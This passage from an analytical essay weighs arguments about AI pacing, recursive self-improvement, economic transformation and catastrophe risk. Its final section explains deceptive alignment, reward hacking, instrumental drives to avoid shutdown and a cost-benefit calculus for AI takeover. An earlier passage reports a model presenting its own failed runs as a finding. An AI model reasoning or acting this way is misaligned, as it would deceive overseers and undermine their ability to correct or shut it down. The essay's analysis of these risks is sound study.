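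The delay is evidence against the strongest claims about competition, because a leading company gave up time that its rivals could use. It probably affects the field little, since other companies can keep working during it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

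Amodei has also proposed that every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for its own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

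Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China proved determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei thinks stopping completely is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

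## Would human-level AI soon produce something far more capable?

If somebody builds human-level AI, it will probably help with the research that produces its successor. The self-improvement premise is that this will soon lead to AI far more capable than people. I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

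But Good showed only that the machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if something other than intelligence limits the pace of research. Good also started from a machine far more capable than a human-level AI, although the owner of a human-level AI could run a great many copies at once.

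### How r works

Recent versions of the argument depend on a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Capability" here means how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips. If r = 2, capability quadruples when cumulative effort doubles. If r = 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for capability to double.

In general, each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes

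2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

| r | Second, third and fourth doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r = 2, an endless series of doublings would take about 41 months, including the first. Nothing can double forever, so some limit would stop the process before then. With r = 0.5, progress becomes very slow even though AI does all the research.

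The model leaves out growth in the number of chips. It also counts only how much work the software does, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says it describes a "labour explosion". He thinks the model may understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham and colleagues show that when software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The data they collect suggest that leading companies' staff grows two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. On these figures, research effort roughly triples each year. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary much more, and so do the values of r that they imply:

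| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, an estimate from Epoch AI) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

The true value could therefore be above or below 1. The data are also poor, because outsiders don't know how much computation companies have used to train models since 2024, or how much of their computing power goes to AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI researchers and by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Both found that software progress would not keep accelerating if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. An explosion would therefore need AI to do much of the research.

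Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use. That is below the threshold, but it has been rising.

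### Do ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on growth assumptions that its defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have not supported well enough. One of his reasons is that researchers find the easy ideas first. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, he illustrates this with work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteen-fold. Companies kept up the pace only by paying for far more research.

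This example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. In those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research increased eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, so r was about 5 by the method above. If AI had done all of the research, and each doubling in chip capacity had doubled the amount of research, progress would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they push r below 1.

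Diminishing returns are that steep in many other fields. Research productivity across many fields has halved about every 13 years. If productivity in the economy grows by 1.5% a year despite this decline, r is only about 0.3. Nobody knows whether AI research will be more like chip design or the rest of the economy, so Thorstad is right that the growth assumptions need more support than their defenders have given them.

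### Amdahl's law

The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part soon sets the pace. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes this. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days of work remain, so the project goes ten times as fast, however good the AI is. If AI does those 90 days of work at only ten times human speed, the project goes about 5.3 times as fast.

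A tenfold gain would still fit a decade of research into a year. The limit also rises quickly as AI takes over more of the work. If AI could do 99% of it instantly, the gain would be a hundredfold. The law therefore gives a good reason to doubt that partial automation will cause an explosion, but it has no bearing on whether the last 10% will be hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result for algorithms. If training a model involves two costs and AI helps reduce only one, progress speeds up until that cost is small and then stalls, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of model.

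Computing power may be harder to replace than people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a company has ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher has a tenth as many chips for experiments. Better researchers could learn more from fewer experiments, but attempts to measure how far skill can replace computing power have been inconclusive.

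The software engineer Ramez Naam made a broader objection in 2010, and Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes it at length. He noted that Intel has been improving itself for decades by using its own chips to design faster ones, yet its growth slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many people working on software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold back progress. Naam still holds that self-improving AI is not leading to superintelligence.

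Intel's history is good evidence that a feedback loop is not enough to cause explosive growth. But people still did essential work at Intel, and Amdahl's law predicts that growth would not run away in that case. The example therefore can't show what would happen if machines did all the work.

### How short can the loop get?

Even with r above 1, each new AI system takes time to build. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop, from one system to the next, the "generation time". His examples range from seconds, for AI that rewrites the software around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to today's chip-making machines. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because they improve only a small part of the system.

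He proves that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose r = 2, but each generation takes at least three months to train and is twice as capable as the last. The doublings speed up until the fifth, which takes three months. After that, capability would grow at a constant rate of 16-fold a year, which is still extremely fast.

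Ord thinks a self-improvement boom could well go through stages. Growth would speed up as AI took over research, continue at a steady, much faster rate, and finally level off. It could level off well short of any theoretical limit on intelligence, for instance because neural networks can't use computation as well as some other design could.

He also shows that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will explode without assuming something about what happens afterwards. An r above 1 today is therefore evidence for an explosion but far from proof, because r could fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

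### Can AI choose what to research?

AI already writes a great deal of research code, but research also requires "taste", the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. If AI lacked taste, people would have to keep supplying it, and the time this took would limit how much AI could speed up research overall, as Amdahl's law describes.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI designs experiments, using eight problems similar to those that AI developers work on. The model under test chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while another AI system, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. They also recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

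The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computation to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

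This matters for the argument about computing power, because a researcher who is twice as efficient gets as much from one hour of experiments as another gets from two. But although the models are reaching good results more quickly, the quality of their final results hasn't accelerated in the same way. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none with an important component that was new to the research literature. But the experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the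 tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton came closer to testing this in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model about 4% of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn note that TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed, so a model could lose marks for being right when the experts were wrong.

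*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six AI models from the literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. The models took up the same topics as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete methods. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on expected success. The proposals least like any human paper did worst, so the models don't seem to be finding good ideas that people have missed.

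These results are compatible. AI can already beat experts at improving a score when somebody has chosen the problem and feedback is quick. It is much weaker at deciding which research is worth doing, and that part of the work may need people the longest.

### One company's speed-up

The best evidence about the whole loop of AI improving AI comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

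These figures are hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4.

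The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after the report came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what it would be if AI accounted for 80% of a near-doubling. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

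They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Run their full model, given a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they all depend on the rapid progress of the past year. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest influence on their forecasts. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. A result that surprising is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason to doubt the result until METR or somebody else repeats it at another company.

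The AI Futures Project's forecasts had been getting earlier before the report. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On most measures, though, progress has been slower than the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario predicted.

A twofold speed-up doesn't settle whether r is above 1. AI can double the pace of research once and then leave it at the new level, whereas an explosion requires each improvement in AI to increase the pace further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets METR's report as showing that nobody has yet seen a bottleneck or strongly diminishing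 returns. That is some evidence that the acceleration will compound, but bottlenecks may appear only when AI does nearly all of the research.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend from TasteVal into two existing models. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better taste alone would cause an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop became self-sustaining under most assumptions if AI did all the research. If people still accounted for a third of research spending, it did so only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, because the results depend on every part of research taste improving as fast as the part TasteVal measured.

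### Far more capable without an explosion

The self-improvement premise doesn't require r to be above 1. When AI takes over research, the pace could jump, and the jump alone would bring a burst of progress. Suppose that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, and that AI takes over all the research and at first does it ten times as fast. The progress in the first year then depends on r:

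| r | Gain in efficiency in the first year | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 17-fold | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | About 250-fold | 5 |
| 1 | About 59,000-fold | 10 |

With r = 2, the process would run into some limit within three months. With r = 0.5, the burst would be disappointing, producing only about as much progress as developers have recently made in 14 months with better algorithms and more chips combined. An r of 0.8 would rule out an explosion but still bring five years of algorithmic progress in one year, which might well be enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it.

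The tenfold jump is an assumption, and it is much larger than the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimate today. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the AI researchers who responded in Katja Grace's 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But researchers in the same series of surveys have predicted AI poorly, so their answers are weak evidence for such a jump.

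A burst might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broader abilities that most jobs need. Ord similarly doubts that unlimited computation would make present methods good at tasks where no program can score the answer. AI could then become far better than people at mathematics, programming and designing AI while still needing their help to decide what is worth doing. Such a system would not be superintelligent, but it might still be very dangerous if it could break into almost any computer.

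## Would far more capable AI transform the economy?

The transformation premise is that AI far more capable than any person will profoundly change the economy and society. Even AI this capable would change little if hardly anyone used it. Fisher and Severini note that the question of whether AI will be transformative comes before the question of whether it will do good or harm, although public debate usually skips the first question. Economists' answers range from growth of 30% a year or more to a gain too small to notice.

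### Workers that factories can build

Economists often describe an economy's output, Y, with the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, A is how productively the economy uses both, and α is about a third. If K and L both double, output doubles. If only K doubles, output rises by just 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), because there are too few people to use the extra machines. Investors can't order more people, so growth in the long run depends on better ideas, which raise A.

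AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. A company that needed more labour could buy chips and robots, and their output would pay for more chips and robots. The stock of machines, which would now include machine workers, would grow each year by

g = s × (Y/K) − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, Y/K is a year's output per dollar of machines, and d is the share of the machines that wears out.

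In today's economy, the saving rate s is roughly 25%, each dollar of machines produces about 33 cents of output a year, and the share of machines that wears out each year, d, is about 5%. These figures give growth of 3.3% a year, close to the world's current rate, so replacing labour is not enough for explosive growth. Machine workers would also have to pay for themselves quickly. If $50,000 of equipment produced $100,000 of goods a year and a fifth of it wore out annually, the same saving rate would give growth of 30% a year, and the economy would double every 2.6 years.

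Machine researchers could then speed up this growth by raising A. Suppose that research makes every machine 10% more productive each time the stock of machines doubles. Growth rises from 30% a year to 35%, 41% and 47% after the first three doublings, and the fourth doubling takes only 1.8 years.

In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly would raise growth about tenfold, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. One reason for caution is that the $100,000 in the example would not hold for every machine. The first machine accountant could earn as much as a human one, but a billion of them would make accounting almost free, and the economy would then be short of something else.

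### The slowest task sets the pace

Many tasks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when more of the others get done. A hospital that can diagnose patients instantly still can't treat more of them without more beds and nurses. If AI does some tasks and people must do the rest, the tasks left to people may hold back the whole economy, much as Amdahl's law describes for a single project.

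How much they hold it back depends on whether people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks and all the workers move into the remaining 10%, so that people do ten times as much of those tasks as before. Let *a* be how many times more of their own tasks the machines do than people used to. Output, compared with today's, is then

Y = (0.9 × *a*^ρ + 0.1 × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ),

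where a lower ρ means that tasks are worse substitutes for one another.

| Machines' output on their tasks | No substitution (ρ → −∞) | Some (ρ = −1) | More (ρ → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 times | 10 | 53 | 79 |
| A million times | 10 | 100 | 316,000 |

In the middle column, a millionfold increase in what machines do raises total output only a hundredfold. Spending also moves towards whatever remains scarce, so when machines do 100 times as much, their share of spending in that column falls from 90% to 47%. Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, largely because farmers became much more productive.

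This objection is strong against endless explosive growth but weaker against the transformation premise. A tenfold rise in output would be about as large as the worldwide rise in output per person since the early nineteenth century. The objection is much stronger if machines can do only a small share of tasks. If they took over 20% and tasks were not substitutes at all, the workers they freed could raise output by only 25%.

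### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the cost it would save on each:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Using it would be profitable for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would cut the labour cost of these tasks by about 27%. Labour is a little over half the total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%.
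4. The gain in productivity is therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the decade.

He treated this as an upper limit because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, the figure fell to 0.53%.

The arithmetic is sound for small changes, but the inputs describe the AI of 2022 and 2023. The 23% came from a study of whether computer vision was worth its cost, and AI has become far cheaper since then. The 27% came from experiments in which chatbots helped people write documents or answer customers, whereas AI agents can now finish some whole projects. The 20% came from ratings of written task descriptions. GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* warns that such studies give conflicting results, so at least some must be substantially wrong.

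The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Every affected task is worth automating | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI also replaces all the labour in those tasks | 20% | 53.5% | 11% |
| The same, for half of all tasks | 50% | 53.5% | 27% |

The lower rows are illustrations, not forecasts, and the formula becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. It also leaves out new products and faster science. A gain of 27% in ten years would be larger than any gain from computers so far, but far below explosive growth.

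AI that can attempt a task may still do it badly. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits. Late-2025 models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, the "superior" level, never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. An employer who needs excellent work would therefore save less than the lower rows imply, at least with models of that date.

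### AI as a normal technology

Even if AI does excellent work, companies, hospitals and government offices still have to adopt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that this will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people adopt at their own pace, not something like a separate species. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

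Their historical example is the electric motor, from which factories gained little for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. At first, owners put electric motors into buildings designed around a single steam engine. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around the production line and trained workers for it.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.

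Kapoor and Narayanan have since refined the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They accuse many AI company heads of technological determinism for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They find the same assumption among some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe.

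In an example about drug development, an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but overlooks that people could also make the trials faster. If so, the pace of change is partly a choice, and the estimate of "decades" isn't fixed.

Public resistance can slow adoption further, or reverse it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the economy, culture and politics and nobody organises against it. Jedlička expects movements to form for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

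None of these writers has to reject the transformation premise, since a change as large as the Industrial Revolution could also take as long.

### The drop-in worker

Electric motors required new factories, but a new employee needs little more than an email account, some documents and a manager. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if AI could do a whole job on the same terms, a company would have little to reorganise. He called such a system a "drop-in remote worker". He expected companies to be so slow to build weaker models into their work that drop-in workers might arrive first and bring a sudden jump in economic value.

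Competition strengthens his argument. An old insurance company may take ten years to change its habits, but a new one staffed mostly by AI would start without them. If the new company could offer the same cover at half the price, customers might move to it before the older company had finished its plans.

The reply works best for jobs that one person can do alone at a computer, in industries that new companies can easily enter. It works much less well for drug trials or power lines, where the delay comes from patients, regulators and landowners. Even an AI researcher that fits perfectly into a drug company has to wait for the trial. The reply also assumes that AI can do the whole job, including the parts that nobody writes down.

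### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Trained human graders compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

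When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes part of that rise to stronger "scaffolding", the software around the models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for testing, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean going from about six successes to about 95. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this result alone establishes that the model can handle tasks that AI previously couldn't.

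A conclusion drawn in 2025 that AI was far from doing real freelance work would have been out of date about a year later. Still, the 41.3% of projects may make up a different share of the total value, because a few expensive projects account for much of the money. The average price was $633, more than three times the median.

The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that high scores would not mean AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that computer use is just one task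 among many in most jobs.

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real job. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the standard for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. All of the work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

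A careful employee would have noticed some of the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In the November retest, Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but still no model met the employee standard on any task.

A score of 82% may save much less than 82% of the labour, because somebody has to find the faults before fixing them. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to arrive as AI reaches 100% on one task after another. It has already done so for simple charts. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. If this pattern is general, employers may benefit little while scores rise from 20% to 80%, and a great deal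 from the last few points.

### Jobs and productivity

Companies have so far blamed AI for only a small share of American job losses. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers normally lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, so these cuts were around 1% of the six-month total. The true figure could be higher, because many companies don't give AI as a reason, or lower, because some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

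Productivity statistics can't yet show much about AI's effect on the economy. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07% a year, too little to detect in national statistics. American output per hour fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third, on the government's first estimate. AI can't have improved enough in six months to explain that change. Economists would need several years of unusually fast growth to be confident that the trend had changed. Spending on data centres makes AI's effect harder to measure, because it adds to output as soon as companies build them, whether or not AI has made anyone more productive. Growth of 30% a year would be obvious in the statistics, and nothing like it has happened.

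### A slow start or a ceiling?

Small effects so far are what one would expect if organisations were slow to adopt AI, and also if AI could never do some essential part of the work. The two explanations predict different things over the next few years:

| Where to look | If adoption is slow | If there is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| New companies that rely on AI from the start | They undercut older rivals | They end up hiring people for the same tasks |
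| Tests on whole projects and jobs | Scores keep rising while output lags | Scores level off well short of 100% |
| Countries that restrict AI less | They pull ahead | They gain little more than others |
| The most committed users | Their gains keep growing | Their gains stop growing too |

AI scores on freelance projects are still rising fast, which supports the slow-adoption explanation. Epoch AI's experience with chart-making also supports it, because staff handed over the task soon after a model could do it. The best evidence for a ceiling comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Those agents used earlier models, and Mowshowitz describes research that Fable 5.2 has since produced for Ethan Mollick as "actually interesting and useful". Nobody has yet put both sets of research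 through the same blind review.

Physical work might also limit growth, since a large part of the economy consists of moving, building and caring for things. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 has controlled robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, although the company never trained it for some of the tasks. Plumbing a house is much harder. Even robots that could do it would spread only as fast as factories could build them, which might take years longer than copying a program. An economy could therefore automate most of its office work quickly and then grow at a pace that depends on how fast it can make robots.

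## Why would the outcome be catastrophe or abundance?

People who agree that AI will transform the economy can still disagree about the outcome premise, that the change will be either catastrophic or wonderful on the whole. The usual argument for catastrophe is that developers will fail to control what very capable AI tries to do. The argument for abundance assumes that developers will keep that control and that people will share the benefits.

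### How AI could get the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it so that it scores higher. They do not write its goals into its code. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this training can produce a misaligned system.

In reward misspecification, the score used to train a system fails to capture what its designers want. The designers of one system trained it to earn points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to win. Instead, it steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right, but the system learns a goal that matches it only during training. In another game, a system learned to collect shields, which protected it from monsters. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

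These mistakes did no harm in a game, but they would matter far more in a system that ran a bank or an army. Developers can improve the scoring and train on more situations, but nobody can list everything people care about, and no training covers every case. Tests also become less informative once a system can tell it is being tested. A system with goals its developers would reject has a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it. Researchers call this behavior deceptive alignment.

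Some people find the idea of an AI catastrophe incoherent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's objection that an AI smart enough to cure cancer would surely see that the cure must not kill everyone. The usual reply is that the AI would understand this but might not care, much as a con artist can understand what a victim wants without caring whether the victim gets it.

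Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises the reply by holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this if intelligence is defined as skill at finding means to an end, but argue that a truly general intelligence would also reflect on its ends, and so might give up monstrous ones. Bales and colleagues answer that there have been people who threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. Those examples are a good reason to doubt that intelligence guarantees decent goals, but they do not show that an AI's goals will probably be bad.

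### Why power helps with most goals

A misaligned AI would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe if it had no use for power. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide range of final goals. For example, an AI that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers, and it couldn't prove any if it were switched off. It could therefore come into conflict with people even if it had no ill will toward them.

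Whether it would try to take control depends on what it stood to gain. Let *v* be the share of its goal that it can achieve by cooperating with people, and *p* the chance that a takeover would succeed. If success would achieve the whole goal and failure none of it, an AI that cares only about the goal does better by trying when

*p* > *v*.

An AI that wants to keep one warehouse tidy can achieve perhaps 99% of its goal by doing its job, so it should try to take over only if it is more than 99% sure of succeeding. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might, by doing its job, get only a millionth of what the planet's resources would allow, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over would be enough to justify trying. It would do even better to wait until its chances improved.

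Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that many goals are like the paperclip goal. For example, she would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that the idea is laughable. The standard reply is that a superintelligence would find it much easier than she would. Grace agrees that it would probably be easier, but asks whether it would be so much easier that takeover became the obvious best move. Nobody has measured either *p* or *v* for a future system, so we cannot answer her question from instrumental convergence alone.

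Some of the subgoals are also less universal than they look. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. They also discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that developers don't pick goals at random from all possible ones. The important question is which goals future systems will actually have, and Bales and colleagues agree that both sides should pay more attention to it.

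### One failure among many developers

If many companies and states can build AI able to take control, all of them have to get its goals right. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* developers fails is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty.

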